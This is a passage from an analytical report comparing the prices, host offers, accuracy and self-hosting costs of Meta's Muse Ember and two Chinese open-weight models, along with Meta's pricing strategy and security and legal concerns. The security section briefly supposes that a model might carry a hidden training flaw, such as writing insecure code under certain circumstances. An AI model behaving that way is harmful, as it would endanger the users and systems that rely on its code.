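| V4.1 Flash from Wafer | $0.045 | $0.044 | $1.20 | $0.068 |
| GLM from StreamLake | $0.060 | $0.012 | $0.20 | $0.021 |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 from DeepInfra | $0.098 | $0.003 | $0.294 | $0.018 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 from Meta | $0.100 | $0.004 | $0.50 | $0.024 |
| V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.150 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.030 |
| GLM from Z.ai | $0.150 | $0.030 | $0.50 | $0.052 |

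OpenInference charged about a fifth of Z.ai's rate for fresh input, but the session cost 8 percent more than with Z.ai. The session cost more than twice as much with Wafer as with DeepSeek, mainly because Wafer charged more for cached input.

OpenRouter publishes the average price customers pay for input once caching is included, and these averages confirm that the host with the cheapest fresh input can cost more overall. For V4.1 Flash, the host with the cheapest fresh input charged $0.051 per million tokens, and its customers paid an average of $0.0219 per million input tokens. Another host charged $0.13 for fresh input, but its customers paid an average of only $0.0069, because it charged a ninth as much as the first host for cached tokens and served 96 percent of input from its cache, compared with 88 percent at the first host.

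Two hosts on the page both charged $0.30 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.006 for cached input, but customers of one paid an average of $0.032 per million input tokens, while customers of the other paid $0.208. The first host's customers paid less because 91 percent of their input was cached, compared with 31 percent at the second. The low share isn't necessarily the second host's fault, since its customers may have sent different kinds of work. A buyer can find out by sending the same agent job to both.

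### A cheap offer compared with Ember

DeepInfra's October rates for V4.1 Flash 1017 were below Ember's launch rates for every kind of token, so DeepInfra was cheaper for any job in which both models used the same number of each. The example session cost 22 percent less with DeepInfra than with Ember. For the token mix in the TraceLab coding records, the saving was 18 percent, and Ember's surcharge on long requests would have increased it. Meta's December price cut made Ember cheaper for the example session. If the cut applies to cached input, the session costs 1.65 cents with Ember 1.1 and 1.84 cents at DeepInfra's October rates.

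StreamLake's offer for GLM depends more on the job. It charged less than Ember for fresh input and output but three times as much for cached input. GLM from StreamLake was cheaper than Ember 1.0 when

C < 5F + 37.5O

where F, C and O are the fresh input, cached input and output. The example session meets this condition. The TraceLab mix, with far more cached text and less output, does not, and it would cost 50 percent more than with Ember.

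Neither offer brings the cost per task down to the 14 cents that Artificial Analysis found for Ember in November. StreamLake charged exactly 40 percent of Z.ai's rate for all three kinds of token, so GLM's 58 cents per task would fall to about 23 cents. DeepInfra's rates were between a quarter and a half of DeepSeek's peak rates. If the 60 cents per task for V4.1 Flash reflected peak rates, the same tokens would cost between 15 and 30 cents with DeepInfra, or about 19 cents with the token mix estimated from the September results. These figures assume that each host finds as much of the input in its cache as the model's maker does.

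For some work, though, a model from a cheap host competes with Ember better than the composite score suggests. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests business workflows, Artificial Analysis gives the September version of V4.1 Flash 68.9 percent, almost the same as Ember's 68.1, according to OpenRouter's page. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash (batch)* lists Artificial Analysis's score for GLM as 60.4 percent, about 8 points behind Ember rather than the 19 suggested by Z.ai's own figure. Both models trail Ember's 40.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, where Artificial Analysis gives GLM 32.8 percent and V4.1 Flash 26.8 percent.

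Batch processing is cheaper still and suits work that can wait, such as sorting a company's backlog of old messages. Three hosts sell it for GLM through OpenRouter, and the lowest offer is $0.023 for fresh input, $0.009 for cached input and $0.068 for output. At those prices, the million routing calls from the earlier example would cost about $30, compared with $150 for Ember 1.0 and $105 for Ember 1.1.

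### How far prices moved in November

OpenRouter's headline price for V4.1 Flash 1017 changed ten times between November 9 and November 26. The table combines the price histories in overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) and *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The last column shows what the million routing calls would cost at each price without caching.

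| Date of change | Fresh input | Output | A million routing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | $0.006 | $0.50 | $56 |
| November 13 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $210 |
| November 14 | $0.038 | $0.50 | $88 |
| November 16 | $0.02 | $0.108 | $31 |
| November 17 | $0.036 | $0.50 | $86 |
| November 19 | $0.035 | $0.15 | $50 |
| November 20 | $0.036 | $0.50 | $86 |
| November 22 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $210 |
| November 24 | $0.03 | $0.20 | $50 |
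| November 26 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $210 |

The input rate varied 25-fold, and the price of the same job varied almost sevenfold. The job cost much less than with Ember on most days, but 40 percent more on a few. The input rate was lowest on November 9, but the job was not cheapest that day because the output rate was still high.

Prices for other models on the marketplace moved similarly. The price of the September version of V4.1 Flash fell 83 percent in one day, from $0.30 and $1.20 to about $0.05 and $0.20, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026). DeepSeek's older V4 Flash 0731 changed price 42 times in 91 days, with its input price ranging from $0.0051 to $0.44.

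overfeed.news attributes these changes to DeepSeek, which is probably a mistake. The headline seems to show the price of a single host, usually the one with the cheapest input, so it jumps when that host changes its rate or leaves. The $0.15 and $0.60 that keep returning are DeepSeek's own off-peak rates. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the headline stayed at $0.15 from October 18 to November 9, although ModelIndex had found cheaper hosts by October 18.

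A company can't safely budget on such prices. It is safer to use the maker's rates, including DeepSeek's peak rates if the work falls in peak hours, and treat anything lower as a saving. The overfeed.news histories also omit cached rates, so they are not enough to estimate the cost of a long agent job.

OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to a chosen host. This prevents a switch to a more expensive host, though the chosen host can still raise its rates. It also prevents a switch to a host that doesn't have the agent's history cached, which can happen because OpenRouter normally sends the next request elsewhere when a host fails. At DeepInfra's October rates, processing a 100,000-token history as fresh input costs about a cent, 33 times as much as reading it from the cache.

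### Precision, limits, speed and reliability

Hosts of the same model can also deliver different results, partly because they differ in numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Z.ai's official GLM weights use 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits roughly halves the memory they need, which lets a host use fewer chips or serve more customers, but can introduce errors. In October, StreamLake and Novita served GLM at 8 bits, while DeepInfra, Decart and OpenInference served it at 4. CoreWeave and Crusoe also served 4-bit versions, but charged Z.ai's rates for fresh input and output.

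Some hosts also shorten the context window. Reka limited GLM to 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model supports, and InferenceNet set the same limit for V4.1 Flash 1017. In Alderson's example of a long session, the history would exceed that limit at the 38th turn.

ModelIndex measured GLM at speeds from 31 tokens per second with Morph to 307 with Reka, which charged $1.60 for output. Fireworks charged exactly the same rates as Z.ai but reached 158 tokens per second, compared with 43 on Z.ai's own service. Using Fireworks could therefore remove much of GLM's disadvantage in waiting time. Artificial Analysis's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page now gives 42.7 minutes per Intelligence Index task on Z.ai's service. If that time fell in proportion to the increase in speed, a task would take about 12 minutes with Fireworks, compared with about 3 for Ember.

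Most hosts were available at least 97 percent of the time, but ModelIndex recorded 82.9 percent for Fireworks' V4.1 Flash service on October 8, and OpenRouter shows 81.8 percent for a "flex" offer, a cheaper tier of service. Privacy can also affect the price. CheaperInference charged $0.07 for fresh input to V4.1 Flash on its standard plan and $0.14 on a plan under which it promises not to keep customers' data.

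### How well hosts preserve accuracy

Artificial Analysis tests whether these differences make a model worse. It runs the official weights on its own machines with the maker's recommended settings, then compares each host's results with that reference. The comparison uses 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 scientific reasoning questions and 25 questions about prompts of roughly 100,000 tokens. The firm repeats each test several times, expresses each result as a percentage of the reference, and averages the three percentages. A host counts as below the reference only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval is below 100 percent.

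Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) reports that 17 of 22 GLM services matched the reference and 5 fell below it. Scores ranged from 78.6 to 104.2. All 22 services for V4.1 Flash 1017 matched their reference, with scores from 97.5 to 101.4. The firm measured the services between October 8 and November 4, so a host may have changed its setup since.

Limits on reply length lowered GLM's scores more than low precision did. All three 4-bit services matched the reference. Two hosts cut replies off at about 32,000 tokens, compared with the 128,000 that Z.ai allows, and about half of their replies to the scientific questions reached the limit before giving an answer. These hosts scored 22.3 and 28.5 percent on those questions, while the reference scored 55.4 percent.

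Two other hosts produced about 30 percent fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested settings and scored about 48.5 percent. Tool calls also failed on two hosts because they returned structured data as plain text. This could prevent an agent from using a tool at all, even when the model had chosen the right one.

The average can obscure a serious failure on one test. A host that matches the reference on two tests but gets only 40 percent of the reference's score on the third still receives 80 overall. Small losses can also go undetected, because the margin of error for the combined score averages about 4 points.

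A weak service can cost less because it writes shorter replies, but those replies stop too early or contain more mistakes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index in August, it found that the lowest-scoring services for two other models wrote about half as many tokens as the reference. For GLM, a host's reply limit and tool calls are therefore worth checking before its price. The choice of host seems less risky for DeepSeek's model.

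### What it takes to run the models

A company can also run either model itself. V4.1 Flash needs a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips or the equivalent. GLM is smaller, and its 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, so they should hold the model and leave room for customers' caches. The company also needs staff who can install the software and keep it running. When V4.1 Flash was released, the standard version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, did not support it, so operators had to use a preview version.

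Spheron, a company that rents out chips, charges $22.04 an hour for four H200s, so a four-chip server for GLM costs about $529 a day. If eight chips cost twice as much, a server for V4.1 Flash costs about $1,058. With Ember 1.0, a company could run about 22,400 example sessions a day for the price of the GLM server, or 44,800 for the price of the V4.1 Flash server. At Ember 1.1's rates, those figures rise to about 32,000 and 64,000. The company in the earlier example, which runs 10,000 sessions a day, pays Meta only $236 a day, so it would lose money by renting either server even if staff cost nothing.

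Above those volumes, renting saves money only if the server can handle the load, which is uncertain. The nearest published measurement is for a larger DeepSeek model on a newer chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens per second per chip for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. V4.1 Flash should need less computation per token, but an H200 is slower than a B200.

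A thousand such requests cost $1.30 with Ember 1.0. To match that price, each rented H200 would have to generate 1,177 output tokens per second continuously while processing eight times as many input tokens. If the SemiAnalysis figure counts only output, a chip running at that speed would be clearly cheaper than Ember 1.0 but slightly more expensive than Ember 1.1, which would take 1,682 tokens per second to match. If the figure includes input, the chip would generate only 178 output tokens per second, and the requests would cost more than six times as much as with Ember 1.0.

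Large hosts have cost advantages that a renter can't easily match. SemiAnalysis estimates that its test would cost a very large cloud company $0.30 per million tokens, or about $1.73 per chip-hour, while Spheron charges $5.51 per hour for an older chip. Hosts can also combine the demand of many customers, so their machines spend less time idle. A company that rents a server to run V4.1 Flash only to save money would therefore have to run it for less than both the hosts and Meta charge. At DeepInfra's October rates, a day's rent for the eight-chip server would have bought about 57,600 sessions.

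## What Meta's conduct suggests about its aims

Meta seems to have deliberately set Ember's launch price to match GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the only two rivals it named. Matching them does not explain why Meta cut its rates by 30 percent a month later. Meta could afford to sell Ember at a loss, but the rates aren't low enough to show that it does, since companies without an advertising business charge similar amounts for DeepSeek's model. Meta also stands to gain from Ember beyond the model's own revenue, because customers who add the flagship, Muse Wonder, spend far more, and because Meta needs cheap models for its own consumer agent.

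### What Meta has said

In November, Meta presented Ember as better value than Haiku or Luna, and in December it compared Ember 1.1 with the same two models. Its charts include neither DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nor GLM 5.3 Flash. But Meta also claimed in November that no model on the full Artificial Analysis leaderboard scored higher than Ember and cost less per task. That claim covers both Chinese models without naming them.

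DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash both cost about four times as much per task as Ember and scored lower, so Meta did not hide a weakness by leaving them out of the charts. It more likely left them out because it expects to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose small models are also proprietary and had the same headline price. It may also have seen no benefit in publicising models that its customers could download.

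Meta sells Ember through its own Model API and through Muse Code, its coding agent. According to TrustList, customers can also use Ember, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder on Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. Many large companies already have contracts with those two providers, so Meta can reach them without first building a large sales force.

Meta's executives have told investors more about the model business as a whole than about Ember. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on July 29, finance chief Susan Li said Meta had launched its API "at a competitive price". Meta was selling Muse Spark 1.1 at the time. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said other companies were offering to pay significantly more for Meta's computing capacity than it had cost. Meta preferred to use most of that capacity itself because it expected a "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence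 rather than selling compute directly".

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on Meta's October 21 earnings call, nineteen days before Ember's release. According to an abridged Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), he described training as a large fixed cost and argued that a company with leading models should therefore take on as much high-margin work for them as it can. He said Meta had set up an enterprise division under CJ Desai to do so. Estrada (2026), in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, describes Meta's models, agents and business tools as a bet on breaking into the enterprise market.

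A low price can make sense without any subsidy because training is a fixed cost. Once Meta has paid to train a model, each additional customer adds only the cost of serving their requests. Any price above that cost helps pay for the training, even if it is far too low for the model's revenue alone to cover the full training cost.

Sales of Ember alone could hardly affect Meta's finances. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, including $63.1 billion from advertising. To add 1 percent to that revenue, Meta would have to sell about 27 billion of the example agent sessions at 2.4 cents each, or roughly 300 million a day.

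Meta spends heavily on AI. Its capital expenditure reached $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst who says investors want to know how the spending will produce returns. Executives therefore have a reason to emphasise margins when they talk to investors, so their remarks are better evidence of the business Meta wants than of what it earns on any one model.

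### Ember's place in Meta's range

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Most come from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026), which recorded them on October 13.

| Model | Fresh input | Output | Intelligence Index | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | 44 | Proprietary |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $4.25 | 37 | Proprietary, customer data kept private |
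| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 | – | Proprietary, Meta may use customer data |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 36 | Proprietary |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | $0.30 | $1.20 | – | Open weights |

Ember undercut Meta's own mid-range model, Spark 1.3. It scored one point lower on the Intelligence Index, at 8 percent of Spark's input price and 12 percent of its output price. Some customers will still prefer Spark for particular work, but many have little reason to keep paying for it. A company trying to protect its existing API revenue would probably have charged more for Ember, unless it expected to lose those customers to Luna or Haiku anyway.

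The Contributor version of Spark is even cheaper, but Willison noted when Spark 1.2 appeared that customers must let Meta use their data "to improve our products" to get the lower rates. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports the same choice for Spark 1.3. Under the standard terms, Meta keeps the data private and does not train on it. Kharisma recommends the Contributor version only for hobby projects, throwaway scripts and batch jobs without sensitive material. That advice would exclude most of the contract reviews and candidate screening that Box describes as uses for Ember.

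For work that isn't sensitive, Spark 1.3 Contributor can be a better deal than Ember 1.0. A million of the routing calls priced earlier, with no caching or extra reasoning, would cost $120 with Contributor and $150 with Ember 1.0. Ember 1.1 is cheaper than both, at $105.

The Contributor discount also shows how loosely Meta's prices follow its costs. Meta charges $1.15 less per million input tokens and $4.05 less per million output tokens in exchange for the right to use the data. If Meta serves both versions in the same way, they cost the same to run. Outsiders can't tell whether the Contributor rates cover that cost. If they do, the standard rates are at least 12 times the cost; otherwise, Meta loses money on Contributor requests and accepts the data as compensation.

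Meta still releases some models with downloadable weights. Zuckerberg named two, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, among the releases of the preceding months. The decision to keep Ember proprietary was therefore specific to this model. Because of it, independent hosts cannot undercut Meta's price the way they undercut the official prices of the two Chinese models, and developers who want Ember must get it from Meta or one of its cloud partners.

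### Matching OpenAI and Anthropic

The launch price is the best evidence that Meta was responding to its American rivals. Luna and Haiku already cost $0.10 and $0.50, and Meta is unlikely to have arrived at the same two prices by calculating its costs. A note on Meta's launch chart also describes Ember's costs as estimates at "proposed pricing", which suggests that the price was still provisional when Meta prepared the figures. This is weaker evidence, because another caption on the chart calls the same pricing list pricing.

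Meta had tried to undercut its rivals before. When it launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut the prices of their small models so much that Meta had much less room to undercut them. Meta matched their main rates and charged less for cached input.

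One point against this explanation is that Meta was already selling input at $0.10 through Spark 1.3 Contributor, which Kharisma described on September 8, two weeks before Luna reached that price. But Contributor's output rate is $0.20, and its customers give up data, so its pricing doesn't explain Ember's exact pair of prices.

The December cut is harder to explain as price matching. Luna's and Haiku's costs per task were the same in Meta's November and December charts, so Meta does not seem to have been following a new cut by either company. The Chinese models may have influenced the decision. The cut probably made the example agent session cheaper on Muse Ember than on DeepSeek's model at the October price charged by the host DeepInfra. The timing fits a response to such hosts, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Meta wanted a clear price lead over Luna and Haiku.

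### Selling below cost

A price can be below cost in three senses. It may not cover the chips, electricity and data centres needed to answer a request. It may cover those but bring in less than Meta could earn by renting out the same chips. Or it may cover both the running costs and the lost rental income but never repay the cost of training. Meta loses money on each additional request only in the first case.

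DeepSeek's finances suggest that Ember's rates could cover the cost of serving it. Reports in August 2026 put DeepSeek's gross margin above 50 percent, meaning that the direct costs of providing its service were less than half of its revenue. If that margin applied to the example agent session, which costs customers 2.97 cents with off-peak V4.1 Flash, serving the session would cost DeepSeek at most about 1.5 cents. Meta charged 2.4 cents for the same session at launch and now charges about 1.7 cents, so a company with DeepSeek's costs would earn a gross profit at either price.

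At the December price, though, whether Ember 1.1 sells for less than DeepSeek's cost depends on assumptions about DeepSeek's margin and traffic. If the margin reflects peak as well as off-peak prices, and customers send requests evenly through the week, DeepSeek's average session brings in about 3.6 cents and could cost up to 1.8 cents to serve, slightly more than Ember 1.1's price.

The August figure also covers the whole company and predates V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek sells for much less than its former flagship. The new model's margin could be lower, or its smaller cache could have kept the margin high. Nobody outside Meta knows how large Ember is, so Meta's costs could be higher or lower than DeepSeek's.

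In October, the independent host DeepInfra undercut Ember's launch rates, even though it has no social network revenue to cover losses. Its offer may have been a promotion, so this doesn't prove that the rates are profitable, but Ember's price alone is poor evidence of a subsidy.

There is better evidence that Meta is willing to lose money to gain users. Levytam reports that Ember 1.1 is free until December 15, so Meta is selling it below cost for that week. In October Zuckerberg said Meta does not price its devices to make large profits on the hardware, and that cash from the core business would let it expand the Muse personal agent before the agent pays for itself. Meta expects its hardware division, Reality Labs, to lose about $15 billion next year, according to 东方财富网. However, the devices and the agent are consumer products, and Zuckerberg described the API as a high-margin business.

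Meta could afford a subsidy. If serving Ember 1.0 cost Meta twice what it charges and customers ran 100 million of the example sessions every day, Meta would lose about $860 million a year. That is 0.6 percent of the roughly $140 billion it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

The stronger argument against a large subsidy is the shortage of chips. Zuckerberg told investors in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". If that is still true, every chip that serves Ember at a loss is one Meta could have rented out at a profit or used for advertising. This doesn't rule out a subsidy, because Meta may value the developers it attracts more than the rental income. Developers adapt their instructions, tests and error handling to a model, and each adjustment makes switching to another model more work.

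One way to test whether the price has actually taken work from the Chinese models would be to compare the three models' shares of tokens on OpenRouter before and after November 9. The comparison would leave out customers who buy directly from a maker or run the weights themselves. It would also have to exclude the free week, when developers may send Ember a lot of work they wouldn't pay for. Token counts would also understate Ember's share of completed jobs, because DeepSeek's model seems to use about twice as many tokens for the same task.

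### Passing on lower running costs

Some of Ember's low cost clearly comes from efficiency. Ember 1.1 appears to finish the same tasks with about a fifth fewer tokens than the November model, which lowers the customer's bill even at unchanged rates. Efficiency may not explain the 30 percent rate cut, for which Meta must have made each token cheaper to serve, accepted a smaller margin or increased a subsidy.

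Meta has been working to make its models cheaper to run. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta would distil its largest models' abilities into smaller, more efficient ones. In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's outputs. According to TrustList, Meta said Ember was the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full, which may be an example of distillation. Zuckerberg also expected the Muse personal agent to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. At a steady pace, that would reduce the cost of the same work by about 17 percent a month. The forecast is about the agent, not Ember, but a 30 percent cut after a month is not wildly out of line with it, especially as improvements tend to arrive with new models instead of gradually.

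The surcharge on long requests is harder to explain by costs. When Meta dropped it in December, the price of fresh input in those requests fell by 77 percent. Long requests need more memory, so a surcharge can reflect a real expense, but engineering is unlikely to have removed three quarters of that expense in 29 days. Either the November rate for long requests was well above cost or the December rate is below it, and in both cases at least part of the change was a commercial decision.

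Meta also has a reason apart from the API to make small models cheap, because it runs the Muse personal agent, which most people will use free of charge. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent by October, and about a quarter used it on any given day. If each of those 2.5 million daily users had the agent run ten sessions like the example, the work would cost about $25 million a day at list prices with Muse Wonder and $0.6 million with Ember. Meta doesn't pay itself list prices, but the ratio shows why it would want a small model for most of the steps.

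Meta has not said that Muse runs on Ember, but it tested Ember on its internal Personal Superintelligence Index, which measures personal and knowledge work. Ember scored 46.8, compared with 37.0 for Luna and 36.1 for Haiku. Meta's executives also named payments for other companies' AI tokens among the reasons for rising expenses in both the second and third quarters. A cheap model of its own could replace some of those purchases. If Meta needs Ember for its own products, outside customers help pay for a model it would have trained anyway, so it can charge them less than a company that depends on API sales could.

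### Drawing customers to Muse Wonder

Ember could also earn money for Meta indirectly, by bringing in customers who then buy Muse Wonder. The example agent session costs 98 cents with Wonder, about as much as 42 sessions with Ember. If a customer uses one Wonder session to plan a job and ten Ember sessions to carry it out, Wonder accounts for four fifths of the $1.22 bill. In October, when Zuckerberg described the high-margin services Meta could sell to companies, he spoke of Wonder and its stronger successors.

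Meta makes the combination convenient by offering both models through the same API, coding agent and two outside clouds. But Ember's price gives customers little reason to pair them. If the customer in this example replaced Ember with off-peak DeepSeek, the bill would rise by only 6 cents, or 5 percent. Customers can also run Ember just as easily under another company's planner.

Ember can also take work away from Wonder. On Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows, it did as well as Wonder when partial success counted. Meta loses about 96 cents in revenue each time a customer moves one of the example sessions from Wonder to Ember. When chips are scarce, the real loss is smaller, because Meta can use the freed capacity for another customer or for its own products. Still, a company whose main aim was to sell Wonder would have had reason to keep a wider gap between the two models.

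### Control, security and the law

Customers also choose between Meta and the Chinese models for reasons other than price. A company that downloads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM 5.3 Flash can keep the same version indefinitely, adapt it to its own data and run it where no supplier sees its requests. If one host raises its price, the company can move to another without changing models. With Ember, Meta controls the version, the rates and who may use it. Meta's price changes have so far favoured customers, but they show how quickly the terms can change. Meta can also restrict access by location, as it did in July when it offered Muse Spark through OpenRouter only to US developers.

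The main concern about the Chinese models is security. Customers who use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own service send their data to a Chinese company, which they can avoid by running the weights on an American host or their own machines. But wherever it runs, the model could still have a hidden flaw or bias from its training, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances. Comparing a host's copy with the official weights wouldn't reveal such a flaw, because the official weights would contain it too.

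On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says the chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The companies they cite include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

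These recommendations are not law, but they already matter to companies that sell to the government, which might have to replace a Chinese model and repeat their tests if Congress adopted them. For a firm running 10,000 of the example sessions a day, off-peak DeepSeek would cost about $130 a day more than Ember 1.1, while some hosts would charge close to Ember's price. Those differences are small next to the cost of a forced change or a lost contract. The recommendations would favour Ember over its Chinese competitors whatever their prices. They would also favour Muse Spark Open, which gives customers downloadable weights from an American company.

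Buyers may have doubts about Meta too. On October 21, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal, according to Gerut, and Meta plans to appeal. The case concerns Facebook users' data, not the API. But a company that chooses an American supplier to protect confidential documents will want to check which data terms apply to its account, especially since Meta sells a cheaper version of another model in return for the right to use what customers send.
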